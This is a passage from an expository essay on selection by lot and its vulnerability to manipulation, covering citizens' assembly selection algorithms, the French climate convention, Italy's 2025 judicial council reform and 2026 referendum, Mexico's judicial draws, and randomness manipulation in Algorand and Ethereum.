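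Token amounts from experiments with students can't be applied directly to a ministry, but the calculation does show that the choice depends on how often appointments are for sale and how much damage a bought official can do. It also assumes that leaders know what their decisions will do. Leaders in all three leadership experiments knew this because the money and the options were on the screen. Members of a citizens' assembly, however, have to learn most of what they know about a question from the assembly's organisers.

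## Citizens' assemblies: selection, agenda and outside influence

A citizens' assembly, which researchers often call a mini-public, is a panel of ordinary people who study a public question and recommend what to do about it. Members usually meet over several days or weekends to hear experts, discuss the evidence and vote. Assemblies in Ireland led to constitutional change on same-sex marriage and abortion, and France has held national ones on climate policy and assisted dying. Organisers say they choose the members by lot, but the draw is only one of several steps in selection, and nobody has to serve.

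### From invitation to panel

The organisers first invite thousands of people at random. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reported that typically only 2 to 5% agree to take part. These volunteers tell the organisers their age, sex, education and region, and sometimes their opinion on the question. The organisers set a quota for each trait, and a computer program draws a panel of volunteers that meets all the quotas.

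President Emmanuel Macron announced the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019 in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The convention recruited by telephone. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers generated 300,000 phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and chose 190 of those who were willing. Of the 178 they summoned, 104 attended every session and ten never came.

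A simple draw from the pool of volunteers would reproduce its imbalances. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a climate assembly in a country where people who are not very concerned about climate change make up 18% of the population but only 5% of the volunteers. A draw of 100 members would include about five such people, but the quota might require at least 16. The program therefore has to give some volunteers a much better chance of selection than others.

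Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, half of them graduates, and 5% of the graduates volunteer but only 1% of the others do. The pool then has 250 graduates and 50 non-graduates. If each group gets 20 seats on a panel of 40, a graduate in the pool has an 8% chance of selection and a non-graduate has a 40% chance. Both groups still get 20 seats for every 5,000 people invited. But the quotas cannot make volunteers resemble the people who declined. The French organisers set no quota for attitudes to climate change, and their members were more concerned about the environment than the public was.

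An organised group can exploit the low response to invitations. If 2% of the population support a campaign and every supporter accepts an invitation, while only 3% of other people do, supporters will make up about 40% of the pool. Quotas for age and region would hardly reduce that share if the campaign's supporters come from all ages and regions. Courts avoid most of this problem by making jury service compulsory.

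Selection also departs from a simple lottery in other ways. In countries such as Germany, municipalities hold the contact details, so organisers can invite people from only a limited number of cities, a problem that Gölz, Maly and colleagues study in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*. Some members also drop out at the last minute, which upsets the balance of the panel (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026, *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*).

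### Lying to get a seat

Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie about themselves. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with proportions taken from a real selection. The organisers of a ten-person panel on climate policy reserve two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, who make up 20% of the population, and eight for people who are more concerned. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned.

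A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth is one of 96 people competing for eight seats, so her chance is about 8%. If she claims to be less concerned, she is one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40%. If she wins, she also takes a seat meant for someone with the opposite view.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when more people lie.

| Volunteers who lie | Chance for those who claim less concern | Chance for those who claim more concern | Seats the less concerned can really expect |
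|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.3% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 8.4% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 25% | 8.7% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 10% | 10% | 0.4 |

Once 16 volunteers are lying, there is nothing left to gain from lying. Of the 100 volunteers, 20 then claim to be less concerned, and 16 of them are lying. The pool appears to match the population exactly, so an organiser might take it for an unusually good one.

Organisers can check a volunteer's age or address, but not their opinions. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can entirely remove the incentive to lie. If one group volunteers less often than another, its members must have a better chance of being selected, or the quota will not be met.

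### What the algorithms try to achieve

Some selection algorithms reward lying much more than others. Leximin, which many organisers use, makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This is fair to people who would otherwise have almost no chance, but it does not limit the highest chances.

Flanigan and colleagues prove that a single liar can sometimes guarantee their own selection under Leximin. Their proof is abstract, but a concrete example shows how this can happen. Suppose a panel must be half urban and half rural, and also half supporters and half opponents of some policy. The pool consists mostly of urban supporters, with a few rural supporters, a few urban opponents and no rural opponents. Meeting both quotas requires equal numbers of urban supporters and rural opponents, so no urban supporter can be selected. If one of them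 pretends to be a rural opponent, Leximin can select another urban supporter alongside the liar. Leximin raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible, and the other urban supporters have a chance only when the liar is on the panel, so it selects the liar every time.

An alternative called Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible. That protects well against lying but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises

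highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

If the average chance is 10%, the highest 40% and the lowest 5%, the score is 4 + 2 = 6. Lowering the highest chance to 20% would improve the score to 4.5, even if the lowest fell to 4%. In seven of nine real selections, Goldilocks came within 10% of the best achievable result for both the highest and the lowest chance. The most a liar can gain under Goldilocks shrinks proportionally as the pool grows, if every combination of traits in the pool is common enough and the number of liars stays the same.

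Even a good algorithm can leave volunteers with very unequal chances of selection. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) compared four algorithms on 47 real selections. With each algorithm, at least half of the selections had one or more volunteers who were practically certain of a seat. A briber who knew the list of volunteers and their traits could identify such a person before the draw and secure a seat with one bribe. In one British selection with 250 volunteers for 20 seats, a briber choosing at random would have needed to bribe about 12 people for each seat.

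### The most random draw the quotas allow

De Azevedo and Gölz wanted to make the panel as unpredictable as the quotas allow. They measure unpredictability by entropy:

H = −Σ p(P) × log p(P)

Here p(P) is the chance of drawing panel P, and the sum covers every panel that meets the quotas. Entropy is highest when all those panels are equally likely. In principle, an organiser could make them equally likely by drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas.

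Suppose the pool has two rural and five urban volunteers, and the panel needs three people, exactly one of them rural. Of the 35 possible groups of three, 20 meet the quota. If groups are drawn at random until one meets the quota, four draws in seven will succeed on average, and each valid panel has a one in 20 chance of being chosen. Real assemblies often have 20 to 30 quotas, so this method could take too long to be practical.

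Their program, MaxEntropy, gets the same result by counting. It goes through the volunteers one by one and counts how many valid panels include each person, given the choices already made. In the example, ten of the 20 valid panels include the first rural volunteer, so the program selects her with probability one half and then counts again for the next person. Counting panels for real pools requires many shortcuts, but MaxEntropy drew a panel in 78 of 86 real cases.

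MaxEntropy distributes chances somewhat less equally than Leximin, but it gives organisers no discretion over the draw once they have set the quotas, and under certain assumptions it resists lying as well as any algorithm can. The usual versions of Leximin and Goldilocks choose from a small set of panels, so some volunteers may nearly always appear together, and a briber who knew this could gain several seats at once. Unpredictability, which De Azevedo and Gölz mention as an obstacle to bribery, probably does protect the panel as a whole, but not a seat held by a volunteer whose rare traits put her on every valid panel.

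Organisers can also hold a verifiable draw. They publish an anonymised list of, say, 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, then draw three digits in public with a lottery machine. Anyone can count how many panels include a given volunteer. But a briber who can match the list to real names has only 1,000 panels to consider, so it would be wise to hold the draw soon after publishing the list.

Observers of a public draw cannot tell whether the people in the pool got there honestly. Between 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia describe this as a breach of procedure rather than bribery, but opponents of the assembly's recommendations used it to question the assembly's impartiality.

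The assembly had 99 members besides its chair. If seven had voted as a bloc while the other 92 were each equally likely to vote either way, the bloc's side would have won about 77% of the time instead of 50%. On questions where opinion was lopsided, seven votes would not have changed the result.

### Who frames the question

Once the members are known, the easiest way to influence them may be through the organisers. The French prime minister named two people from think tanks to chair the climate convention's governance committee. They chose 13 more members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities, and two seats rotated among the citizens. The committee set the agenda, supervised the process and appointed 19 technical and six legal experts.

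The committee divided the work into five themes: housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. All five concerned the demand for energy, so the assembly largely did not address supply, including the future of nuclear power, which produces most of France's electricity. Members also voted with little information about what their proposals would achieve. The technical experts rated each measure's effect on emissions only as low, medium or high, and shared these ratings a few days before the final vote. They never estimated the combined effect.

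The members showed some independence from the organisers. Some of them kept the carbon tax off the agenda, and they asked for and got a seventh session. They approved 149 measures and rejected one, a 28-hour working week. Giraudet and colleagues, social scientists who observed the sessions, concluded that the committee had strongly framed the discussion but left members free to choose. That seems reasonable, though nobody can know what the members would have proposed if energy supply had been the sixth theme.

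The organisers encouraged members to meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions. From the sixth session, however, they kept the group discussions and drafting confidential to prevent outsiders from influencing the measures. This removed one way for lobbyists to influence the text, but also made it harder for the public to see who had shaped it.

Interested parties had another chance to influence the outcome after the convention finished. Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of them: a change to the preamble of the constitution, a 4% tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. The government rewrote the others into a bill that, by its own estimate, would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target. Members of the National Assembly then proposed more than 7,000 amendments. When the citizens met again in February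 2021, they gave the follow-up average scores of 2 to 3 out of 10, although about 20 of them seem to have voted zero in protest whatever the measure.

The convention also weakens the argument that people drawn by lot have no political career to protect. About a dozen of its 159 participants became public figures, and at least six joined leading parties and ran for office, some successfully. There is no sign that ambition affected their votes, but a party could offer a future candidacy to a helpful member, just as an industry can offer a job to a helpful regulator.

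In 2019 the parliament of German-speaking Belgium created a permanent Citizens' Council to set the agenda for its citizens' assemblies. The council's 24 members are drawn by lot from earlier assemblies and serve for 18 months. They choose a question, call a new assembly to discuss it and follow up on the recommendations. This prevents ministers from picking convenient questions, but it also gives interested parties 18 months to try to win over council members.

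### What nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have measured how often outsiders bribe or lobby members of assemblies, or how often they succeed. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini publics*, a study of the Belgian model, notes that only a few studies have begun to examine capture. Those studies suggest a threat worth taking seriously, and the paper warns that assemblies will become more attractive targets as they become more prominent. Assemblies have mostly given advice that governments could ignore, and such advice may not be worth a bribe. A clean record so far would therefore be weak evidence that an assembly with the power to make law would resist corruption.

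Most of the available evidence concerns the people who commission and run assemblies. In *Deliberative Integrity* (2025), Lucy Parry and Nicole Curato warn that governments or companies could exploit assemblies for political or commercial gain. They interviewed 62 people in the field, and Curato summarises the results in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*. Some authorities set narrow questions or restricted the experts and information available to members. Some organisers felt they had to accept work with too little time or a predetermined outcome, because refusing could put their organisation's finances at risk.

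An organiser who depends on the next government contract has a reason to please the government even if no one offers a bribe, as did the Chinese monitoring firms that wanted more contracts from the cities they monitored. Interviews can show that this pressure exists but not how common it is, and people may not want to admit giving in to it.

Whoever governs a citizens' assembly decides its question, its experts, and how members reach and confirm their recommendations. In *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, Saintraint (2026) draws on the Irish assemblies to argue that researchers should study how assemblies are governed as well as the quality of the discussion. Curato recommends independent oversight and giving members a say over the agenda and the choice of experts.

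### Bagg's oversight juries

Bagg thinks much of this dependence comes from asking citizens to make policy. Laws compete for money and attention, so judging one well requires knowing about many other subjects, and novices would have to rely on whoever trained them. Bagg thinks splitting the work among single-subject bodies would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to divide up the subjects and set each body's budget.

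The French convention offers some support for this argument because it had a very broad task and its organisers made an important choice about energy before the members arrived. But the members' resistance over the carbon tax suggests that citizens can sometimes challenge the framing after a few weekends.

Bagg would instead use citizens drawn by lot to check particular decisions for capture. A "citizen oversight jury" would meet for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a company at the public's expense. Service would be compulsory, so juries would not be limited to people who volunteer. Advocates for the two sides would supply most of the information, so jurors would know whose interests each speaker represented and would not have to trust a supposedly neutral organiser.

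Outside groups or anonymous officials could bring a case before a jury by making an accusation. The law could also automatically require a jury for large mergers or defence contracts. Depending on the law, jurors could cancel the decision in question or only refer it to judges, experts or legislators for review.

The law would also set the standard of proof. Challengers to a defence contract might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the supplier had manipulated officials. Challengers to a merger might only have to show that it would harm the public, whatever the companies had intended. Bagg argues that people can often recognise a decision that violates the public interest even when they disagree about the best one. Jurors do not need to know the best way to auction broadcasting rights to see that the auctioneer should not take bribes from a telecoms company.

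Bagg admits that a legislature could design the juries in a biased way, and that companies could try to bribe jurors. He expects anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the case to protect jurors, as they usually do in trials. He worries most that another body with the power to block decisions would favour the status quo. For example, a polluting company might use a jury to delay a new environmental rule by accusing the regulator of favouring a competitor.

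Opposing advocates may not be equally skilled. A company defending a merger worth billions can hire better lawyers than a consumer group can, and jurors who depend on the advocates will miss any argument the advocates don't make. Public funding for challengers could narrow the gap. Bagg mentions existing schemes that reimburse successful challengers, but those help only groups that can afford to pay first. He presents the juries as an experiment worth trying, so their effect on corruption remains unknown.

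### Could a legislature be chosen by lot?

Some supporters want to go much further and give citizens drawn by lot the power to make law. Landa and Pevnick object mainly that such legislators would never have to stand for election.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero had already challenged the assumption behind this objection in *Against Elections* (2014). Voters can hold a politician to account only if they know what the politician has done and can tell whether it was good for them. Guerrero argues that on most complicated questions they know neither, while the affected industries follow every detail, so elections make politicians answer more to those industries than to the public. He would replace the general legislature with many smaller ones, each covering a single subject such as farming or health. Each would have about 300 members drawn by lot for three years, with a third replaced every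 year.

The experiment in Burkina Faso partly supports Guerrero's point about information, since elected leaders clearly did better than those chosen by lot only when the accounts were public. But even when the accounts were secret, elected leaders did no worse. And Guerrero's legislators would serve for three years, which would give lobbyists plenty of time to get to know them.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, one of the researchers who observed the French convention, defends lawmaking by citizens drawn by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that accountability does not have to depend on re-election, because legislators can also answer for their decisions by explaining them in public, working openly and letting other citizens force a referendum on a law they dislike.

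The French convention shows how hard it can be to meet those conditions. Its organisers closed the drafting sessions to keep lobbyists out, and its members voted against sending their technical measures to a referendum. A wealthy industry could also finance a referendum campaign, although persuading millions of voters in public is different from privately persuading a few hundred legislators.

Many reformers propose a compromise that pairs an elected chamber with one chosen by lot. Bagg thinks this is better than a legislature chosen wholly by lot, because parties would still contest the agenda in public. He prefers versions in which the chamber chosen by lot mainly checks the elected one for capture. But members chosen by lot would still have to judge laws on many subjects, and he expects them to rely on parties for guidance.

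## Italy and Mexico: lots in choosing judges and their governing councils

Italy's High Council of the Judiciary (CSM) manages the careers of all Italian magistrates, who include both judges and prosecutors. It recruits, transfers and disciplines them, and chooses the head of each court and prosecutor's office. It also assesses them every four years until their seventh assessment, and a magistrate who fails twice in a row loses the job. In October 2025 the Italian Parliament approved a plan to choose by lot most of the people who make these decisions.

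*Il referendum sulla giustizia* (2026), an official voter guide from the Consiglio regionale del Piemonte, describes the council's current membership. The council has 33 members. The President of the Republic chairs it, and the two most senior magistrates of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, also sit by right of office. Magistrates elect 20 members. Parliament elects the other ten, known as lay members, by a three-fifths majority from law professors and experienced lawyers.

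### Factions and the Palamara affair

Most magistrates elected to the council belong to a *corrente*, an organised faction within the National Association of Magistrates (ANM). The factions began as groups with different views of a judge's role. Biondi (2026), in *La scelta dei componenti dei Consigli superiori della magistratura*, sees nothing wrong with members bringing such views to the council. The problem arises when they owe their seats to a group and favour it in return when filling senior posts. Politicians have changed the election rules eight times, but none of the changes freed the council from the factions.

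The lay members of the CSM also have patrons. *Il sorteggio dei componenti laici del CSM e dell'Alta Corte* (De Carlo, 2026) reports that seven of the eight who served from 2014 to 2018 had previously held elected political office.

In 2019 a criminal investigation showed how some of the bargaining worked. Luca Palamara, a Rome prosecutor, had led the ANM and been a member of the council. Investigators who suspected him of corruption had installed spyware on his phone, and one night in May it recorded a meeting at a Rome hotel where he, several council members and two members of parliament discussed who should become the city's chief prosecutor. At the time, the Rome prosecutors were trying to put one of the two politicians on trial. Several council members resigned, and in 2020 the council's disciplinary section expelled Palamara from the magistracy.

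The affair exposed what Carucci (2026), in *Democratic Triumph or Missed Opportunity*, calls opaque networks between factions and politicians. Much of what they traded was support for one another's candidates, which is closer to Venetian *broglio* than to bribery. Random assignment of cases does little to prevent such deals, because it does not affect who runs the office.

### The reform of October 2025

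The far-right leader Giorgio Almirante proposed in 1971 to fill some of the magistrates' seats on the council by lot, and a group of magistrates called Articolo 101 later campaigned for the idea as a way to break the factions. A justice minister considered it in 2019 but gave up because the constitution requires magistrates to elect their members of the council. Giorgia Meloni's government therefore set out to amend the constitution.

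The amendment, which the Italian Senate published in 2025 as *Norme in materia di ordinamento giurisdizionale*, would have separated the careers of judges and prosecutors and given each profession its own council. Apart from the members who sit by right of office, two-thirds of each council would have been drawn by lot from all judges or all prosecutors, and the remaining third from professors and lawyers on a list elected by Parliament. Members would have served for four years and been ineligible for the next draw.

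A new High Disciplinary Court of 15 judges would have taken over discipline. The President of the Republic would have appointed three of them, a draw from another parliamentary list would have supplied three more, and draws among senior magistrates the other nine. *La ratio del sorteggio* (Zei 2025) notes that four-fifths of the court would have been chosen by lot. The draw for the three prosecutors' seats might have involved little chance, because De Carlo says very few prosecutors have both the 20 years' service and the experience at the Court of Cassation that the text required.

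### A full draw for magistrates, a list for Parliament

Italy had about 7,180 judges and 2,235 prosecutors in 2022. If council members had been drawn by lot from all of them, no faction could have promised anyone a seat, and each faction would on average have won seats in proportion to its membership. De Carlo cites an unofficial estimate that about a quarter of magistrates are independents, who would have sat on the councils far more often than they do now.

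Faction members could still have won seats in the draw, and Biondi expects that factions would also have courted the independents who won. After four years, those independents would have returned to careers that the next council controlled, so they could still have hoped for favours. But because nobody could have known who would sit on that council, a promise of promotion would have been hard to believe.

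Lay members, by contrast, would have been drawn only from a list chosen by Parliament, although more than 130,000 lawyers and professors would have qualified. The Medici kept control of Florence by choosing which names went into the bags, and a parliamentary majority might have used the list in a similar way. The amendment did not say how long the list had to be or how large a majority had to approve it.

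Italy already has a list of this kind. If Parliament ever puts the President of the Republic on trial, 16 citizens drawn by lot from a list of 45 join the Constitutional Court. Since 1972 the parties have nearly always agreed on the 45 names in advance, in proportion to their strength, and approved them in a single vote by simple majority. Biondi warns that if Parliament had treated the new list the same way, the governing parties could have chosen every name on it. Under the present three-fifths rule they generally have to bargain with the opposition, so the lottery could have increased the governing parties' influence over the lay seats. A law requiring Parliament to elect each name separately could have kept the three-fifths rule.

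De Carlo calculated how drawing ten lay members from a list of 30 would affect the balance between parties. The table adds other lists, calculated with the hypergeometric formula used in earlier sections.

| Names on the list | Names chosen by the governing majority | Chance that any one name is drawn | Chance that the opposition gets at least half of the ten seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 100% | 0 |
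| 15 | 9 | 67% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 12 | 50% | 32.5% |
| 30 | 18 | 33% | 34.4% |
| 30 | 20 | 33% | 16.9% |
| 30 | 30 | 33% | 0 |

A list of ten names for the ten seats would have left nothing to chance. De Carlo thinks the wording might have allowed such a list, but that the Constitutional Court might have struck it down because it so plainly defeated the purpose of the draw. He and Biondi both favour about three names per seat. A longer list makes it harder to get a particular person onto the council, but lengthening it beyond 15 names hardly changes the balance between the parties. That balance depends much more on who writes the list. If the majority chooses all 30 names, the draw only decides which of its candidates will serve.

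Lay members would have held only a third of the drawn seats, but a united third can dominate a divided council. Suppose all ten lay members vote together and each of the 20 magistrates is equally likely to vote either way. The lay members then need six magistrates to join them for a majority of the 30, which happens about 98% of the time. If the lay members instead split six to four, the larger group's side wins about 59% of the votes and ties another 16%. In practice, magistrates would often agree with one another and could then easily outvote the lay members. Still, a disciplined group of lay members would have gained more influence as the lot broke up the factions. Each council would also have had to choose its vice-president from its lay members.

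### Independence, accountability and competence

Supporters of the reform argued that the council carries out high-level administration and is not a parliament of judges, so its members do not need to represent currents of opinion. They also argued that a magistrate who owes nothing to a faction can judge colleagues more fairly. Carucci, who thinks there were good reasons to welcome the reform, notes that the Yes campaign included some left-wing voters and associations of criminal lawyers as well as the governing parties.

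The ANM led the No campaign with support from the opposition parties. They argued that a lottery would make members unaccountable to the magistrates they govern. In Deputati PD's *Separazione delle carriere* (2025), the opposition Democratic Party argued that the reform weakened judicial independence and aimed at future political control. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, wrote to the government in October 2025. According to JURIST's *Italy voters reject judicial reform in constitutional referendum* (2026), she urged it to take the utmost care to keep the new councils free of political influence.

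The argument about accountability is weaker here than for a legislature, because members of the present council cannot stand for immediate re-election, so magistrates already cannot punish a bad member at the next vote. But those who elect or appoint a member take responsibility for the choice, and Biondi objects that a draw removes this too. She also fears that a council chosen by lot would carry less weight in a conflict with the government, and one of the council's main jobs is to protect magistrates from politicians.

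Competence seems to me the harder problem for the reform's supporters, so it deserves a closer look.

Magistrates qualify through an examination in law, which does not test whether they can choose the head of a large office or settle a dispute between courts. Biondi expects that novices would rely heavily on the council's staff, including magistrates who work there as secretaries and are not chosen by lot. Candidates for the present council must have passed three professional assessments, but she thinks the amendment, read literally, would have ruled out such a requirement for the draw. She accepts that a lottery might make more sense for the disciplinary court, because its role would have been judicial rather than managerial. This fits the view of Bagg and others that lots work best for narrow questions with an existing standard.

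Both sides also argued about how much the amendment left to later laws. Those laws would have set the rules for the list and decided whether only volunteers would enter the draw and whether magistrates could refuse to serve. A draw among volunteers would have given factions a reason to get their own members to volunteer. Carucci replies that the constitution already leaves the council's election rules to ordinary law, and that the President and the Constitutional Court could have checked the new rules.

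### The referendum of March 2026

The amendment fell short of a two-thirds majority in Parliament, so its opponents could demand a referendum, held on 22 and 23 March 2026. With nearly all polling stations counted, 53.74% had voted against the reform on a turnout of 58.93%, according to Interior Ministry figures in La Sicilia's *Justice Referendum* (2026). Carucci gives 53.3% against. The difference probably comes from votes cast abroad, where the Yes side won, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026).

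The result is weak evidence of what Italians think of drawing lots. Voters had to give one answer on separate careers, two councils, the draws and the disciplinary court. Many were also judging the government, so someone who liked the lottery but distrusted Meloni could easily have voted No. Verfassungsblog's *Neither What Italy Needed, Nor What it Deserved* (2026) found that the vote largely followed party lines, and Carucci cites an analysis in which 60% of No votes came from a wish to preserve the original constitution.

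The old system therefore stayed in place. More than 9,000 magistrates could vote on 25 and 26 October 2026 for the council that will serve from 2027 to 2031, according to Sky TG24's *Elezioni Csm, al via le votazioni per rinnovo membri* (2026). Zazoom's *Il Csm svolta a sinistra* (2026), summarizing the newspaper il manifesto, reports that about 90% voted, though many left their ballots blank or spoiled them. Progressive factions won 11 of the 20 seats, including seven for the faction Area, according to Zazoom's *Csm il centrosinistra punta alla vicepresidenza dopo il referendum* (2026). *Il nuovo Csm* (2026), in the right-wing newspaper Secolo d'Italia, presents the result as confirmation that the factions were more alive than ever.

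### Mexico's draws before an election

Mexico used lots to decide which judges would face election first. A constitutional amendment of September 2024 required all the country's judges to be elected by popular vote, starting in June 2025 with the Supreme Court and about half of the other federal posts. For circuit and district judges, the Senate counted vacancies and planned retirements toward that half, then drew the rest by lot in public in October 2024. The draw made it harder for the governing party, Morena, to single out judges whose rulings it disliked. But it only affected the timing, since the amendment scheduled the other half for election in 2027.

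Lots also narrowed the field of candidates. The president, Congress and the Supreme Court each had a committee to evaluate applicants. For each circuit or district post, each committee was supposed to list the six best applicants, and a public draw would cut each list to two. Morena and its allies held the presidency and Congress, which gave them influence over two of the three committees. If four of the six people on a list were government favourites, a simple draw of two would include at least one of them 14 times out of 15. If all six were favourites, the draw would make no political difference.

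The Mexican Supreme Court's committee stopped work in January 2025 after a judge ordered the process halted. The Senate then drew candidates by lot from that committee's eligible applicants without the planned evaluation. Skipping the evaluation prevented the committee from favouring anyone, but it also removed the check on quality.

Only about 13% of voters took part in the election. Printed guides telling people whom to vote for circulated beforehand, and all nine winners of Supreme Court seats appeared on them. The draws could not protect the election from such guides, because the draws took place before the vote and left voters with long lists of unfamiliar names. Observers from the Organization of American States advised other countries in the region not to copy the model. The new Supreme Court took office in September 2025.

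## Computer networks: random committees with dishonest members

In a digital currency, thousands of computers, rather than a bank, keep copies of one ledger. They have to agree on which payments to add next, even though an attacker may control some of them. The attacker usually wants to spend the same money twice by convincing some computers that he paid one person and the rest that he paid another. Computer scientists call the problem of reaching agreement despite dishonest participants Byzantine agreement, and most methods of solving it need more than two-thirds of the participants to be honest.

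The participants reach agreement through several rounds of voting. If everyone voted in every round, the messages would overload the network. A committee of a few hundred or a few thousand can decide much faster. But a permanent committee gives an attacker a short list of machines to break into and owners to bribe, so designers draw committees by lot and replace them often. Mowbray and Gollmann studied the Venetian procedure with similar networks in mind.

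*Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016) calls its version "cryptographic sortition" and cites Athens, Florence and Venice as precedents. Algorand is now a working currency and still uses a lottery of this kind.

### A lottery that each computer runs for itself

In Algorand, each computer works out privately whether it has won a seat, using a verifiable random function (VRF). A VRF turns a secret key and a public input into a number that looks random. The same key and input always give the same number, so the key's owner can't keep trying for a better one. Nobody can predict the number without the secret key. The function also produces a proof, which anyone can check against the owner's public key to confirm the number is genuine.

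Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, in *Algorand*, a later paper with the same short title, describe the draw in detail:

1. The ledger contains a public random number, the seed. Each computer feeds its secret key, the seed and the name of a role into the VRF. The role might be voting in the second step of the current round.
2. The result tells the computer how many seats it has won, usually none. Owners with more currency have a better chance.
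3. A computer that has won sends out its vote and its proof in one message. Until then, nobody else can tell that it is on the committee.
4. The other computers check the proof and count the vote. The member has nothing more to do, because the next step has a new role name and therefore a new committee.

Suppose participants hold a billion units of currency in total and the committee should have about 1,500 seats. Each unit then has a 1.5 in a million chance of winning a seat. Someone with 100,000 units has about a 14% chance of winning at least one seat.

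Algorand's users add payments to the ledger in batches called blocks. According to Algorand's *Consensus Overview*, each block normally takes three steps. A few winners propose blocks, and the network keeps the proposal with the lowest VRF number. One committee then votes for that proposal, and another checks it for double-spending and certifies it.

The proposer of a block also supplies the next seed by applying the VRF to the old one. To stop people from picking a secret key that would win with a known seed, the network accepts only keys registered well before anyone knew the seed.

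### Attackers who wait for the draw

An attacker who must choose which computers to break into before the committee is drawn faces the same problem as someone bribing people before a lottery. He needs to break into far fewer if he can wait until the members are known. Some earlier designs kept the same committee for a day or so, and were secure only if breaking into its machines took longer than that. Chen and Micali assumed a much more dangerous attacker, who could take over any computer instantly, provided that honest users kept two-thirds of the money.

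Even this attacker does not know whom to corrupt before the members vote, and afterwards he cannot take their votes back. He could still seize a member's machine and use its signing key to cast a second, contradictory vote. Algorand's *Security Model* explains that users therefore sign with a fresh key each round and delete it afterwards. Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues point out in *Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain* that the software does not delete the key after every message, which briefly leaves it open to theft. They think the designers probably accepted this because real attackers cannot break into a machine instantly.

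An Athenian briber had a few hours between the morning draw and the vote, but a briber in Algorand has no time to approach a member unless that member wants to be bribed. A willing member could show him the winning ticket before voting, since the proof that convinces the network would also convince a briber. A briber could also promise to pay any committee member who votes his way. He could easily check who had earned the money because the votes are signed and public, unlike those in Athens. The private draw protects honest members from attack, but the network still has to rely on too few members being willing to sell their votes to change the result.

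### Ethereum's public draw

Ethereum, the second-largest digital currency by market value, uses a lottery to choose who proposes each block and announces the winners in advance. Its participants, called validators, each deposit at least 32 units of the currency. Time is divided into 12-second slots, with 32 slots to an epoch, and one validator proposes a block in each slot. A shared random number called RANDAO determines the proposers.

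Each proposer contributes to RANDAO by signing the number of the current epoch. The software scrambles the signature and mixes it into the running total. Each proposer has only one valid signature per epoch, so proposers cannot choose what they contribute, but they can leave their contribution out by withholding their block. The total at the end of an epoch determines the proposers for the epoch after next, so everyone knows who those proposers are at least six minutes before they act.

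The last proposer in an epoch can calculate the result with and without their own contribution and pick the better one. Someone who controls the last two slots can choose among four results, and someone who controls the last k slots can choose among 2^k.

A staking service is a company that runs validators for many depositors. One with 20% of the total deposits can expect 6.4 of the 32 slots in an honest draw. If it controls only the last slot of an epoch, it can compare two draws, but to get the second it must withhold its block and lose it. It gains by withholding only if the second draw gives it at least two more slots than the first. On average, this choice is worth about 0.8 of a block.

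Such opportunities do not arise in every epoch, so the long-run gain is smaller. Alpturer and Weinberg calculated this gain for simple withholding in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024). Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues then added forking in *Forking the RANDAO*. In forking, an attacker builds on a hidden block and then publishes it, so that the network discards an honest block and its contribution to RANDAO.

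| Share of deposits | Share of blocks from withholding | Share of blocks from withholding and forking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 21.0% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 32.8% |
| 40% | 42.6% | 47.5% |

These figures treat all blocks as equally valuable, but several in a row can be worth more than the same number spread out. With five consecutive blocks, for example, a proposer might be able to manipulate a price that other programs rely on. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) models a large bonus for such a run. With an illustrative bonus size, an attacker with 30% of deposits earns about 10% more than an honest participant, compared with about 5% when every block is worth the same.

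An attacker may also want to control one particular block. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, estimate that a service with 28% of deposits could secure a chosen slot 65% of the time by manipulating several epochs in a row, and that one with 33% could do so 99.5% of the time.

A proposer can sell the power to bias the draw, and *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a program that auctions it. The proposer reveals the contributions for the final slots, bidders offer money for the results they prefer, and the proposer can then produce the result that attracted the most money. Brokers at the port in Madagascar apparently had to pay an insider privately for the same service.

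Algorand's seed has a similar but more limited weakness. An attacker with the two best tickets can hold back the better one and so choose between two seeds. Gilad and colleagues reduce the opportunities to do this by changing the committee lottery's seed only once every several rounds.

### Looking for manipulation

Nagy and colleagues searched Ethereum's records from September 2022 to October 2024 and found no statistically significant evidence of manipulation. Lido, the largest staking service, controlled the end of an epoch tens of thousands of times. In 12,883 epochs, it published all of its closing blocks even though it would have earned more by withholding at least one.

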